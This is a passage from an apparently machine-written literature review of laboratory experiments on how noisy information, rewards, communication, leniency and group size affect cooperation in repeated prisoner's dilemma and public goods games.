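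At every level of accuracy, central rewards produced the most cooperation and peer rewards produced the highest earnings. Participants strongly preferred the central system. An earlier preprint, *The Role of Reward in Cooperation-Enhancing and Welfare-Improving Under Imperfect information* (Pan, Li and Zhu, 2022), likewise found that rewards raised cooperation and welfare when reports contained errors, and that most people favoured them even when errors were very common. Shandong University's *Collaborative Paper by Zhu Chengkang, Niu Xiaofei and Li Jianbiao Published* (2025) attributes this to the link between contributing and being rewarded, which remains despite the noise.

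Under the registered rules, though, that link is too weak to persuade a player who cares only about money. If all four members contribute everything and share the points evenly, each receives three points, worth 9 tokens. A player who stops contributing gains 12 tokens and loses those 9. The expected loss is smaller when half of the reports are wrong. If the others reward only people who appear to have given all 20 tokens, a full contributor qualifies half the time and a complete free-rider one time in forty, so a free-rider loses an expected 4.3 tokens or so in rewards. Rewards must therefore have worked partly on people who were willing to cooperate anyway and wanted a sign that others noticed, or on players who misjudged what free-riding would earn them.

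The arithmetic also explains how one system can produce more cooperation while another produces higher earnings. A point spent on a 1:3 fine destroys four tokens, while a point given as a reward creates two. If members give away all their points instead of keeping them, each earns 41 tokens rather than 35 in a group that contributes everything, and each also gains 6 tokens in a group that contributes nothing. Peers may have given away more points than the authorities did.

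Outside the laboratory, a reward may be worth no more to the recipient than it costs the giver, in which case it only transfers money. Rewards also must be paid in every round in which people cooperate, whereas a credible fine costs nothing once everyone contributes and reports are accurate. Noise narrows that gap because groups keep paying to fine people who only appear to have defected. Five rounds under each system is also a short trial, since contributions without fines usually take about ten rounds to decline.

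### Messages and related errors

Talking can help before a game, when players are unsure what the others intend, and afterwards, when a player wants to explain an apparent defection. All the experiments that test this under noise used two players.

*I'm just a soul whose intentions are good* (Arechar, Dreber and colleagues, 2017) studied a repeated game with execution noise, in which a player who chose to cooperate sometimes defected by accident. With each choice, players could send a message saying which action they had intended, and they were free to lie. Most messages were honest, although most participants lied at least once.

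The messages raised cooperation when cooperating paid well and lowered it when it paid less. This makes sense if honesty depends on what a player hopes to gain later. A player who expects to profit from long cooperation wants her partner to know that a defection was an accident. A player with little to gain from it can defect on purpose and call it an accident, so her partner has less reason to believe any excuse. Arechar and colleagues conclude that such messages help only where players already have a selfish reason to cooperate.

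The effect of talking before the game seems to fade under noise. Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, found that such talk produced very high cooperation at the start of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. With accurate reports, it was enough to keep cooperation high and stable. With noisy reports, cooperation started just as high but then declined steadily.

Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*, asked whether players could use a pattern in the errors to sustain cooperation. The idea comes from theoretical work by Awaya and Krishna on cartels. If two firms charge the same price, their sales tend to rise and fall together with demand. If one firm secretly undercuts the other, their sales stop moving together, so comparing the two firms' sales gives better evidence of cheating than looking at either firm's sales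 alone.

The experimenters built a simple version of this for 136 students in Konstanz, who chatted for two minutes before each of seven repeated games. Both players saw a public report of each player's choice, and each report was wrong 20 percent of the time. Mutual cooperation earned each player 26 points on average and mutual defection 16, while a lone defector earned 34 and the partner 8. After each round the game had an 80 percent chance of continuing. In the control condition, the errors in the two reports were independent. In the other condition, whenever both players had made the same choice, the reports were either both right or both wrong. If the reports differed, exactly one player had defected, and the cooperator knew it was the other player. The reports differed 68 percent of the time when one player defected alone, and never when both cooperated.

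In theory, this should have made a large difference. A player who cooperates until the reports differ, and then defects for good, can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least 54 percent. With independent errors, the threshold for the corresponding strategy is 81 percent, just above the 80 percent chance used in the experiment, so selfish players should not have cooperated.

Players cooperated 78 percent of the time when errors were linked and 79 percent when they were independent. Players with linked errors understood the pattern, since an estimated 56 percent of them used strategies that relied on whether the reports matched. But most of those strategies never returned to cooperation after a mismatch. An estimated 76 percent of players with independent errors kept cooperating whatever the reports showed, compared with 26 percent when errors were linked. Better information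 about defection led to more retaliation, which offset any gain in deterrence. Cooperation also fell faster over the first five rounds when errors were linked, by 19 percentage points instead of 9 (p = 0.02). In the chats, nearly all pairs tried to coordinate and most proposed mutual cooperation, but hardly anyone discussed what to do if the reports differed.

The trick would be less useful in a larger group. With two players, a cooperator who sees a mismatch knows who defected. With three or more, she can learn that somebody defected but not who, so she can only punish everybody. Talking might still help in larger groups. In the large online experiment by Alsobay and colleagues, the chance to talk predicted the outcome better than any other feature, though everyone saw accurate reports.

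### Net payoffs

The designs differ too much for an exact ranking, but most of them can be put on the scale of possible gain used above.

| Remedy | Players | Reports wrong | Possible gain achieved | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap accurate reports, with peer fines | 4 | 50% unless improved | 39–49% | Bonn, 50% wrong: 10% with fines, 44% without |
| Expensive accurate reports, with peer fines | 4 | 50% unless improved | 9–17% | same |
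| Collective fine, if adopted beforehand | 4 | 40%, total exact | 44%; last ten rounds 50% | no fines: 50%; last ten rounds 34% |
| Errors linked across players, with chat | 2 | 20% | 78% | independent errors, with chat: 79% |

The Hamburg experiment had no groups without fines, so the Bonn groups are the nearest comparison for paid accuracy. They played the same game with different students and for half as many rounds. When half of the reports are wrong, cheap accuracy appears to undo most of the damage from fines, bringing groups back to roughly where they would have been without them. It may do better in a long game, because contributions in Hamburg stayed fairly stable for twenty rounds, while the Bonn groups without fines had slipped to 34 percent of the possible gain by their second five rounds. When full accuracy cost 2 tokens, groups would probably have earned more without fines.

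The two-player results are much higher, but linked errors contributed little to them. Both conditions allowed chat but not fines, and a player with only one partner can stop cooperating without hurting anyone but that partner. For comparison, majority voting on fines in Sydney achieved 32 percent in groups of five, with far fewer errors than in Hamburg or in the experiment with collective fines.

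Earnings with rewards can't be compared directly with earnings in the other games, because giving rewards creates money that those games don't contain. Rewards did raise earnings above those of groups without them at every level of accuracy, which has rarely happened with fines under noise. A fair comparison with fines would require giving both kinds of group the same extra points and counting only what the group gains from contributions, minus what it spends on incentives.

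## Leniency and forgiveness in repeated games with errors

Fines and rewards both need a stage in which players can pay to change one another's earnings. Many groups lack this stage, so a member who suspects a free-rider can only stop contributing. If the suspicion is wrong, that response can end cooperation that everybody wanted. Researchers have studied the problem mostly in the two-player prisoner's dilemma, where withdrawing cooperation hurts only the suspect. They describe players by their strategies, which are rules for choosing a move after any sequence of earlier moves.

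### How one error spreads

A player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. A player using tit-for-two-tats defects only after the partner has defected twice in a row. A player using grim cooperates until either player defects, then defects in every later round. A player using lenient grim switches to permanent defection only after two (or, in another version, three) consecutive rounds in which at least one player defected.

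Suppose a cooperator loses 2 points and the partner gains 8. Two cooperators earn 6 points each and two defectors earn nothing, while a lone defector earns 8 and the partner loses 2. In round 2, Anna means to cooperate with Ben, but an error turns her choice into a defection. In the table, C means cooperate and D means defect, and Anna's move is listed first.

| Both players use | Round 1 | Round 2 (error) | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Average points each, later rounds |
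|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | C, C | D, C | C, D | D, C | C, D | 3 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | C, C | D, C | C, C | C, C | C, C | 6 |
| Grim | C, C | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D | 0 |
| Lenient grim | C, C | D, C | C, C | C, C | C, C | 6 |

With tit-for-tat, Ben copies Anna's defection while she copies his cooperation, and they keep punishing each other in turn. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) attributes the strategy's problems to this vulnerability. Only another error can end the cycle, and it may restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. In a very long game, two tit-for-tat players cooperate only half the time, however rare the errors are.

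Tit-for-two-tats combines leniency (not retaliating after the first apparent defection) with forgiveness (returning to cooperation after having punished). It keeps cooperating after a single error, but it also never punishes a partner who defects every second round. Tit-for-tat is forgiving but not lenient, and lenient grim is lenient but never forgives.

### Slow to anger

*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) reports the best-known experiment on how people handle such errors. The experiment paired 384 people at a Harvard laboratory in games that had a 7/8 chance of continuing after each round, so games lasted eight rounds on average. After each game, participants switched to a new partner, and most played around ten games.

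Cooperating cost 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the session, for a benefit-to-cost ratio of 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4. In the main conditions, each intended choice had a 1/8 chance of turning into its opposite. Other sessions, all at the highest ratio, had an error rate of 1/16 or no errors. This was execution noise, so a mistaken defection cost the partner points. Players learned when their own choice had flipped, but they saw only their partner's actual choice, not the intended one.

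Selfish players can sustain some cooperation in equilibrium at the higher ratios, but not at a ratio of 1.5. The table covers the last four games of each session, when players had some experience.

| Benefit-to-cost ratio | Error rate | Cooperation, all rounds | Still cooperated after partner's first defection | Returned to cooperation after punishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1/8 | 32% | 17% or 29% | 15% |
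| 2 | 1/8 | 49% | 63% | 18% |
| 2.5 | 1/8 | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 4 | none | 78% | 42% | 19% |

(Fudenberg and colleagues report leniency at the lowest ratio as 17 percent in their text and 29 percent in a table. Both figures are far below the others.)

Players facing an error rate of 1/8 cooperated in 49 to 61 percent of rounds when a cooperative equilibrium existed and in 32 percent when none did. The largest change from games without errors was in leniency. Between 63 and 77 percent of players kept cooperating after a partner's first defection, compared with 13 to 42 percent without errors. The range for games without errors includes two earlier experiments. In a questionnaire, many participants said they had assumed the first defection was a mistake.

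The payoffs help explain why leniency jumped once the ratio reached 2. Cooperating for one more round costs 2 points, whoever the partner is. If the defection was an accident, that round can preserve mutual cooperation, which is worth 6 points a round at the highest ratio but only 1 point at the lowest. Lenient players therefore don't have to believe that most defections are accidents. At a ratio of 4, about 77 percent of players used strategies that began with cooperation, so only about a third of first-round defections were accidents.

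Fudenberg and colleagues were surprised that players were slightly more lenient when errors were rarer, since a defection should then be better evidence of bad intent. But the share of cooperative strategies was also higher, at about 89 percent. By the same calculation, roughly a third of opening defections were again accidents, so players had no reason to become harsher.

Fudenberg and colleagues tested whether more generous players were also more lenient by ending each session with a dictator game, in which a participant decides how much money to give to a stranger. People who gave more were no more likely to be lenient. The researchers conclude that leniency came mainly from strategic thinking.

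### What lenient players earned

Many strategies produce the same moves when nobody defects, so an observer can't always tell which one a player is using. Errors help distinguish them by showing how players respond to defection. Fudenberg and colleagues listed twenty strategies, drawing partly on participants' own descriptions. They assumed that each person used one strategy throughout but sometimes made mistakes, then calculated which mix of strategies made the observed choices most likely. The method recovered the correct mix when tested on simulated players.

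The table shows the most common strategies at an error rate of 1/8. The last column gives the points a strategy would earn against the estimated mix of opponents in an average game at a ratio of 4. For comparison, two players who always intended to cooperate would earn 42 points each, and two who always intended to defect would earn 6.

| Strategy | Ratio 1.5 | Ratio 2 | Ratio 2.5 | Ratio 4 | Points per game, ratio 4 |
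|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0% | 3% | 0% | 6% | 28.1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 19% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 29.0 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 5% | 0% | 17% | 20% | 29.7 |
| Tit-for-three-tats | 1% | 3% | 5% | 9% | 29.6 |
| Two defections after two defections | 0% | 11% | 11% | 12% | 29.6 |
| Grim | 14% | 7% | 11% | 4% | 24.0 |
| Lenient grim (two rounds) | 6% | 18% | 2% | 5% | 27.9 |
| Lenient grim (three rounds) | 6% | 28% | 24% | 11% | 29.2 |
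| Always defect | 29% | 17% | 14% | 23% | 21.0 |

Lenient strategies made up about 60 percent of strategies at each of the three higher ratios, but only 18 percent at the lowest. At each of those three higher ratios, the most profitable strategy that people used was lenient. Grim did badly because a pair of players has a 23 percent chance of at least one error in any round, so two grim players cooperate for only about four rounds before an error permanently ends their cooperation.

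At a ratio of 1.5, people who always defected earned more than the others, and lenient players did poorly. At 4, always defecting earned the least of the strategies in the table, yet almost a quarter of players did it. Many of them rarely cooperated, so they couldn't find out that cooperating earned more. Leniency has an advantage only when enough partners cooperate and the gains from cooperation are large enough. The evidence for this advantage also comes from simulated matches between the estimated strategies, since nobody randomly assigned strategies to people.

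At a ratio of 4, a player who defected first and then switched to tit-for-two-tats would have earned 29.73 points, slightly more than the 29.67 for the best strategy in the table. Nobody seems to have played this way. Tit-for-two-tats was not an equilibrium in any condition, and its success depended on partners not exploiting it.

Lenient grim is more stable. Without errors, a player could safely defect in the first round, because one defection brings no punishment. With errors, an accident in the next round would then end cooperation permanently, and the chance of one is 23 percent. At a ratio of 4, this risk makes the two-round version an equilibrium for any error rate between about 3 and 28 percent, although it is not an equilibrium without errors.

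Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2016 as part of a project that tested the reliability of laboratory economics. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the attempt as successful, meaning that it found a statistically significant effect in the original direction. That supports the experiment's main result but does not confirm the detailed strategy shares.

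### When the signal gets noisier

Players in the Harvard experiment saw each other's actual moves, but the 240 Ohio State University students in Aoyagi and Fréchette's *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy* (2009) saw only a number that combined both players' choices with random error. Both members of a pair saw the same number after each round. It averaged 20 if both had cooperated, 18 if one had defected and 16 if both had defected. Two cooperators earned 25 points each, two defectors earned 16 each, and a lone defector earned 28 while the partner got 15. The game had a 90 percent chance of continuing after each round. Players saw their earnings only at the end of a game, so they couldn't use them to work out the partner's move.

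The table gives earnings as a share of the possible gain from cooperation, so 0 percent means mutual defection throughout. The third column gives the most that players could earn in a symmetric equilibrium if they cared only about money.

| Typical size of the error | Possible gain achieved | Theoretical maximum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 100% |
| 1.4 | 77% | 95% |
| 5.7 | 70% | 49% |
| 14.1 | 47% | 0% |
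| No signal at all | 27% | 0% |
| Accurate information, new partner every round | 42% | 0% |

Earnings fell with each increase in error, and the first four rows all differ by more than chance would explain. Players earned less than the theoretical maximum when there was little noise and more than the maximum when there was a lot, as people also do when they cooperate with strangers they will never meet again. All the conditions began at about the same level, but over several games players cooperated more where cooperation is theoretically possible and less where it is not.

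Even mild noise harmed cooperation here, whereas Fudenberg and colleagues detected no harm at an error rate of 1/16. One reason may be how players used the information. In every noisy condition but one, the simplest rule fitted best: cooperate if the latest number is above some threshold, and otherwise defect. A player following this rule ignores earlier numbers, so one unlucky number is enough to stop them cooperating. Players could still be lenient by lowering the threshold. Aoyagi and colleagues later noted that as the noise grew, players tolerated lower numbers before punishing and needed less good news to resume cooperating.

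Their own experiment used separate reports on each player, with a 10 percent chance of error. The 206 participants at New York University played games that averaged ten rounds, with a benefit-to-cost ratio of 3.8.

| | Accurate reports | Noisy public reports | Noisy private reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation, all rounds of last four games | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Cooperated again after cooperating and seeing a bad report | 41% | 55% | 47% |
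| Estimated share of lenient strategies | 33% | 48% | 51% |
| Estimated share of forgiving strategies | 46% | 53% | 45% |

Cooperation was higher with noisy public reports than with accurate ones (p < 0.01). The 2019 version of the paper argues that changes in strategy soften the effect of noise on earnings. The estimated shares of each strategy are less certain than the cooperation rates. For example, the rise in the share of lenient strategies from accurate to private reports has a p-value of 0.13.

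Private reports give players another reason to be lenient. Suppose Ben receives a false report that Anna defected. Anna doesn't know this, and if Ben retaliates, she sees a defection with no apparent cause. Her response will then look unprovoked to him. If Ben ignores the report, Anna never learns that anything went wrong. But if Anna knows he will ignore bad reports, she can defect more safely. Theorists have found that any cooperative equilibrium with private reports requires players to randomize in complicated ways. The participants cooperated at the same rate as players with accurate reports, but nothing suggests they had worked out such an equilibrium.

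An estimated 20 percent of players with private reports, 11 percent with public reports and none with accurate reports seem to have kept a tally of reports about their partner. The tally starts at zero, rises by one for each good report up to a maximum of two, and falls by one for each bad report down to minus two. The player cooperates while it is at least zero. Once the tally reaches two, it takes three bad reports in a row to trigger a defection, but a bad first report triggers one immediately. The rule resembles the account-keeping that makes large groups workable in Sugaya and Wolitzky's theory.

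*Test-then-Punish* (Jordan, 2026) formalizes leniency in a related setting, where players agree to randomize between actions in fixed proportions but see only the resulting actions. Each player keeps testing whether the other's record fits the agreed proportions, and switches to permanent punishment only when there is strong enough evidence that it doesn't. If players are patient, this can sustain any payoffs that a folk theorem would allow. One version of the rule guards only against opponents who deviate in the same way in every round, not those who cheat occasionally.

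### Counting or chance

A player who cooperates after two thirds of first defections may be counting defections or responding to each one at random. Under one such random rule, called semi-grim, the player cooperates after mutual cooperation, defects after mutual defection, and cooperates with a fixed probability after any round in which the two moves differed. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), a study of people playing the repeated game against an AI player with accurate information, cites Breitmoser (2015), who showed that this rule describes human play well when there are no errors. In the equilibrium that the study derives for its own game, the probability is 17 in 24 at the lowest chance of continuation that supports cooperation, which is close to the leniency rates in the Harvard experiment.

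A semi-grim player retaliates after some isolated errors, which can start a feud, but nobody can reliably exploit him by defecting every second round. A player who counts tolerates every isolated error but is easier to exploit.

Fudenberg and colleagues tested for counting by checking whether players responded to their partner's move two rounds earlier, beyond their response to the latest round. They did when there were errors (p < 0.001), but not detectably when there were none (p = 0.247). When the estimates allowed for random strategies, most of the leniency still came from players with longer memories. Both accounts may therefore be right, with people reacting only to the last round when information is accurate and looking further back when it isn't.

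### When noise makes people harsher

Noise does not always produce leniency. *Noisy Payoffs in an Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Evans and Sesmero, 2022) added random gains and losses to earnings and didn't show players each other's moves. Each player had to infer their partner's choice from their own earnings and a hint about whether the partner had earned more or less than an amount the player named.

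In the paper's worked example, two cooperators earn 48 points each, while a player who cooperates with a defector earns 13. A random amount between −24 and 24 is then added to each payoff. A cooperator who ends up with more than 37 points knows that her partner cooperated, and one who ends up with less than 24 knows that her partner defected. Between 24 and 37 points she has to guess, which happens 27 percent of the time whether her partner cooperated or defected.

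Players cooperated less with noise than without it. Without noise, most used tit-for-tat. With noise, more always defected, and those who responded to their partner's behaviour mostly used unforgiving rules such as grim. Evans and Sesmero suggest that players feared missing a partner's defection, so they defected first, and also hoped their own defections would go unnoticed.

Several differences from the Harvard game could explain the contrast. Execution errors sometimes make even a committed defector cooperate by accident, which doesn't happen when only the information is faulty. In the worked example, nearly three quarters of defections against a cooperator are certain to be discovered, which removes the reason to give a partner the benefit of the doubt. Similarly, players became much less lenient under the linked errors that Bao and colleagues tested, where mismatched reports could prove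 a defection.

Leniency is also far from universal under execution errors. In *Individual versus Group Choices of Repeated Game Strategies*, Cason and Mui let individuals and small teams choose from a long list of strategies for the noisy game, and both most often chose to always defect.

### Leniency towards the wrong people

The clearest evidence that leniency can do harm comes from larger groups. Gallo, Riyanto and colleagues (2022), in *Cooperation and Punishment Mechanisms in Uncertain and Dynamic Social Networks*, put 384 students in Singapore into 32 networks of twelve. Each round, a player chose one action toward all the players she was linked to, and she could see their last five actions. The computer also let some pairs cut an existing link or propose a new one each round, 9 percent of pairs in the "slow" condition and half in the "fast" condition. In half the networks, each intended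 action had a 15 percent chance of flipping.

Errors reduced cooperation in both slow and fast networks. The share of all possible pairs who were linked and both meant to cooperate fell from 25.5 to 14.4 percent in slow networks (p = 0.003) and from 28.5 to 19.8 percent in fast networks (p = 0.024). Total earnings also fell, and in slow networks they became negative because two linked defectors both lost points.

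Cutting a link is a targeted punishment because it affects only the two people involved. In fast networks, when there were errors, players were less likely to cut a link to someone who had cooperated at most once in the last five rounds, and more likely to offer such a person a new link. People who cooperated in the first round tended to cluster together when there were no errors, but in fast networks with errors that tendency disappeared (p = 0.046) and defectors stayed connected to cooperators.

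Some of this leniency was hard to justify from the records. When 15 percent of actions flip, a player who always means to cooperate has only a 0.2 percent chance of appearing to cooperate at most once in five rounds. Most lenient players in the Harvard experiment waited for a second defection, which is very different from keeping a link to a person with such a record. A record of two or three cooperative actions in five is more ambiguous, since a steady cooperator gets one 16 percent of the time. Players became more lenient towards people with either kind of record.

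A player in a network who has a record of defection may also have been retaliating. Each player chose one action for all her neighbours, so she could punish a defector only by defecting against everyone she was linked to. Players did defect more when a larger share of their neighbours had defected, but errors weakened this response by roughly a third in slow networks and almost half in fast ones. They also became more likely to defect after a run of cooperation, when others would more easily believe the defection was an accident.

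Gallo and colleagues didn't assign leniency to anybody, so they can't show how much of the drop in cooperation it caused. In slow networks, players were not significantly more lenient about links, yet errors reduced cooperation at least as much as in fast networks. The researchers attribute the drop in slow networks mainly to weaker retaliation, and the drop in fast networks to both weaker retaliation and leniency. Their experiment shows that leniency can protect defectors in a group where people choose their partners, but not that stricter players would have cooperated more.

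### Three or more players

Nearly all the evidence for leniency comes from pairs, and leniency could be either more valuable or more dangerous in larger groups. Suppose that each member of a standard four-player game with all-or-nothing contributions follows a strict version of tit-for-tat, and stops contributing for a round if anybody appeared to defect in the round before. Everybody contributes, but a public report wrongly shows Anna as a defector.

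In the next round, the other three keep their tokens. Anna has received only good reports on them, so she contributes and earns 8 tokens while they earn 28. The round after, nobody contributes, because Anna has seen three defections and each of the others has seen two. If false alarms are the only errors, nobody ever again receives reports that everyone else contributed, and all four earn 20 tokens from then on. After an error, two tit-for-tat players still cooperate half the time, whereas this group stops cooperating entirely within two rounds.

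Groups can be lenient in two ways. They can wait for a second bad report on the same person, as in tit-for-two-tats, although false alarms still become more common as the group grows. They can also tolerate a certain number of apparent defectors in one round. If every member keeps contributing as long as no more than one other member seems to have defected, a single false alarm does no harm. At a 10 percent false-alarm rate, a member of a fully cooperative group of four sees two or more bad reports in only 3 percent of rounds. But then one person can free-ride in every round without consequences. A pair has no second cooperator whose contributions would make this tolerance worth exploiting.

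The benefit-to-cost ratio in the usual public goods games is also fairly low. In the four-player game, contributing a token costs the player 0.6 and gives the other three players 1.2 in total, a ratio of 2. Ambrus and Greiner's three-player game has the same ratio. At that ratio, players in the Harvard experiment were as lenient as at higher ratios (63 percent), but only 18 percent returned to cooperation after punishing.

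More people also have to be lenient in a larger group. Lenient strategies made up about 62 percent of strategies at a ratio of 2. If groups formed at random from those players, 38 percent of pairs would be entirely lenient, compared with only 15 percent of groups of four. If one harsh member deliberately defects in response to a false alarm, the others have to decide whether to tolerate that too. The calculation assumes that people would be as lenient in a group as with one partner, which nobody has established. They might be more patient because withdrawal hurts innocent members, or less patient because they have more people to suspect.

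The existing experiments on groups each leave out something that a test would need.

- In Sydney and Bonn, the groups without fines played games of known length, and the shuffled labels kept anyone from waiting for a second bad report on the same person.
- Aoyagi and colleagues review experiments in which members of a group meet in random pairs each round. A player there can't direct retaliation at the person who defected, and one defection can spread through the group. Duffy and Ochs found that groups of 6 and 14 could not sustain cooperation, although theory allowed it, and later experiments found it only in very small groups. In these games, players saw their current partner's action accurately.
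- Martinez-Martinez and Normann varied the number of players in repeated dilemmas while keeping the main payoffs constant. They attribute the lower cooperation in larger groups to strategic uncertainty, and their summary of the design does not include errors.
- Gallo and colleagues did combine errors with larger groups, but their players could also cut links, so withdrawing cooperation was not the only sanction.

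*Adaptive coordination promotes collective cooperation in repeated social dilemmas* (2024) models repeated dilemmas with two or more players whose actions sometimes go wrong, but it does not test the model on people. No published experiment seems to estimate how lenient people are in fixed groups of three or more when errors occur, the game ends at random, and the only sanction is to stop contributing. Such an experiment would need to keep players identifiable from round to round and vary group size while holding the benefit-to-cost ratio fixed. It could then show whether people in groups wait for more evidence about one person, tolerate more apparent defectors at once, or give up sooner than they would with a single partner.

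## Experiments that vary the number of players

Adding members to a group means that each cooperator has to rely on more people. It can also change how much a contribution is worth to each person, give the whole group more to gain, and make defection spread faster. Experimenters can hold only some of these factors constant, and their choice largely determines whether larger groups cooperate more or less.

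When experimenters double the group size in the four-player game with a per-person return of 0.4, they can either keep that return or keep multiplying the pool by 1.6, which halves the return to 0.2.

| | Four players | Eight players, same return | Eight players, same multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to a player of contributing one token | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Gain to all the other players together | 1.2 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
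| Earnings if everyone contributes 20 tokens | 32 | 64 | 32 |

Contributing does far more good in a larger group if the return to each player stays the same, but if the multiplier stays the same, it does about as much good as before and costs the contributor more.

### When a token is worth the same to each member

An experiment at the University of Nottingham fixed the per-person return at either 0.3 or 0.75 and found that the effect of group size changed direction between the two. Its 364 students played ten rounds in fixed groups without fines, and after each round they saw what every member had done.

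| Per-person return | Players | Contribution, first round | All ten rounds | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 40% | 11% | 0.3% |
| 0.3 | 8 | 52% | 23% | 3% |
| 0.75 | 2 | 77% | 72% | 27% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 71% | 55% | 25% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 74% | 65% | 31% |
| 0.75 | 8 | 77% | 49% | 19% |

At the low return, groups of eight contributed twice as much as groups of four (p = 0.003). Each token contributed cost the contributor 0.7 tokens and gave the other members a total of 0.9 tokens in a group of four and 2.1 in a group of eight. The larger groups contributed more at the start, which suggests that people gave more because their contributions benefited others more.

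The high return made contributing so attractive that cooperation started at around 75 percent in groups of every size, which left larger groups little room to start higher. Instead, cooperation fell faster in larger groups. The difference between groups of two and eight is clear (p = 0.004), but the evidence for a difference between groups of four and eight is weaker (p = 0.071). Many people contribute only as long as others do, so a single free-rider can start a decline, and larger groups are more likely to contain one. If one person in ten always free-rides, 19 percent of pairs include a free-rider, compared with 57 percent of groups of eight.

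Results from most earlier experiments with a fixed return resemble the low-return result. Isaac, Walker and colleagues tested groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. According to Carpenter's *Punishing free-riders* (2006), they found that larger groups contributed at least as much as smaller ones. Zelmer's 2003 meta-analysis of 27 experiments found a modest positive effect of group size on contributions.

### When the total benefit stops growing

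Capraro and Barcelo (2015), in *Group Size Effect on Cooperation in One-Shot Social Dilemmas II*, argue that whether larger groups cooperate more or less depends on how the benefit of full cooperation changes as the group grows. They had already run two online experiments in which people decided only once. In a public goods game with 10 cents each and a return of 0.5, groups of 40 contributed more than groups of 4 (p = 0.0002). In the other experiment, a player could pay 10 cents to create 30 cents, which the other members shared, and groups of 11 cooperated less than pairs (p = 0.04).

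In the public goods game, full cooperation paid each player 20 cents in a group of four and two dollars in a group of forty. In the other game, full cooperation earned each player a net 20 cents regardless of group size. With eleven players in that game, a cooperator gave each of the other ten only 3 cents and relied on ten strangers for any return, instead of one as in a two-player game.

Two well-known models of unselfish behaviour each explain half of this. If people weigh the group's total earnings against their own, they should contribute more in larger public goods games, but group size should make no difference in the game with a shared 30 cents. If people dislike earning more or less than others, group size should matter in the 30-cent game but not in public goods games. Capraro and Barcelo favour a model in which players imagine the group acting as a team and estimate the chance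 that somebody will deviate. It correctly predicts the direction of both effects, but its numerical predictions are well off.

In many real public goods, the first contributions help a lot and later ones add little. Capraro and Barcelo tested such a case with 1,195 people and twelve group sizes from 3 to 100. Cooperating cost 10 cents, and each cooperator added 5 cents to everyone's earnings, but only up to the tenth cooperator. Cooperation rose by about 23 percentage points between groups of 3 and 15, then fell gradually by about 15 points as groups grew to 100.

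A person in a group of 100 may reasonably suspect that ten others will cooperate anyway, in which case her 10 cents would benefit no one. The researchers found that both the rise and the fall in cooperation were statistically significant, but they chose 15 as the turning point after seeing that cooperation peaked there, which makes the test too lenient. A smooth curve fitted to all the data showed no significant effect of group size.

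### When the temptation stays the same

In a repeated game, group size can also change whether cooperation is an equilibrium. *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas* (Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2025) used games in which it did not. In the basic game, each player earned 14 points if everyone cooperated and 10 if nobody did, while a lone defector earned 18 and a lone cooperator 6. These four payoffs were the same for groups of two, three, four, six and nine. When only some of the others cooperated, a player's earnings depended on the share who did. Defecting always gained a player 4 points and cost the others 8 in total.

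Participants in Düsseldorf each played 21 games in groups of changing size. They could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment, and each game ended at a random time, after one minute on average. The screen showed the share of the group that was cooperating, but not which players were.

Cooperation fell steadily as groups grew, from 57 percent in pairs to 13 percent in groups of nine, averaged over the basic game and two harsher versions of it. Pairs and groups of three improved with practice, and their cooperation rates were 29 and 45 percentage points higher, respectively, in the last seven games than in the first seven. Groups of four or more did not improve, and their members almost never all cooperated at once.

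Since the temptation was the same in every group, the researchers attribute the decline to strategic uncertainty. They compare two simple plans. A player can use the permanent trigger or defect from the start. Suppose she thinks that each other player will independently choose the trigger with probability p. The trigger pays off in the long run only if all the others choose it too, which has a probability of p^(n−1). In the basic game, the trigger is the better plan if

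p^(n−1) ≥ (1 − δ) / δ,

where δ is the chance of another round. The table gives the lowest p that satisfies this when δ is 0.9, and the lowest δ at which the trigger is the better plan for a player who thinks each of the others is as likely to choose it as not.

| Players | Lowest p, if δ is 0.9 | Lowest δ, if p is one half |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 0.67 |
| 3 | 33% | 0.80 |
| 4 | 48% | 0.89 |
| 6 | 64% | 0.97 |
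| 9 | 76% | 0.996 |

The permanent trigger strategy is an equilibrium at δ = 0.5 for every group size in the table. Players in larger groups need far more trust in one another to reach it, even though the temptation to defect is the same.

The formula predicts which conditions produce more cooperation better than it predicts how much they produce. Players in Düsseldorf could react within a tenth of a second, so a cooperator who met a defector lost very little before she could respond. By the formula, a player in a pair should have cooperated if she thought there was at least a 0.2 percent chance that her partner would, and a player in a group of nine if she thought there was at least a 45 percent chance for each of the others. Pairs still defected more than 40 percent of the time. The two harsher versions raised the gain from defecting or the loss from cooperating alone. Cooperation was lower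 in both, so it had less room to fall and group size made less difference. The data come from only three sessions, in which the same people played every group size.

Martínez-Martínez and Normann also describe an independent experiment by Boczoń and colleagues (2024), who ran indefinitely repeated dilemmas with two, four and ten players. A player benefited from the others' cooperation only if all of them cooperated. Strategic uncertainty again reduced cooperation in larger groups, and letting players talk to each other improved coordination.

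### When groups form afresh from one population

Duffy and Xie (2016), in *Group size and cooperation among strangers*, showed that larger groups can also make cooperation easier to enforce among people who meet at random. In their game, a computer sorts twelve players into new groups every round. Players don't know whom they have met before, so they can't retaliate against a particular person. They can still support cooperation with a "contagious" strategy, under which a player cooperates until anyone in one of her groups defects and then defects against everyone. One defection eventually spreads through the whole population, so the person who started it ends up facing defection too.

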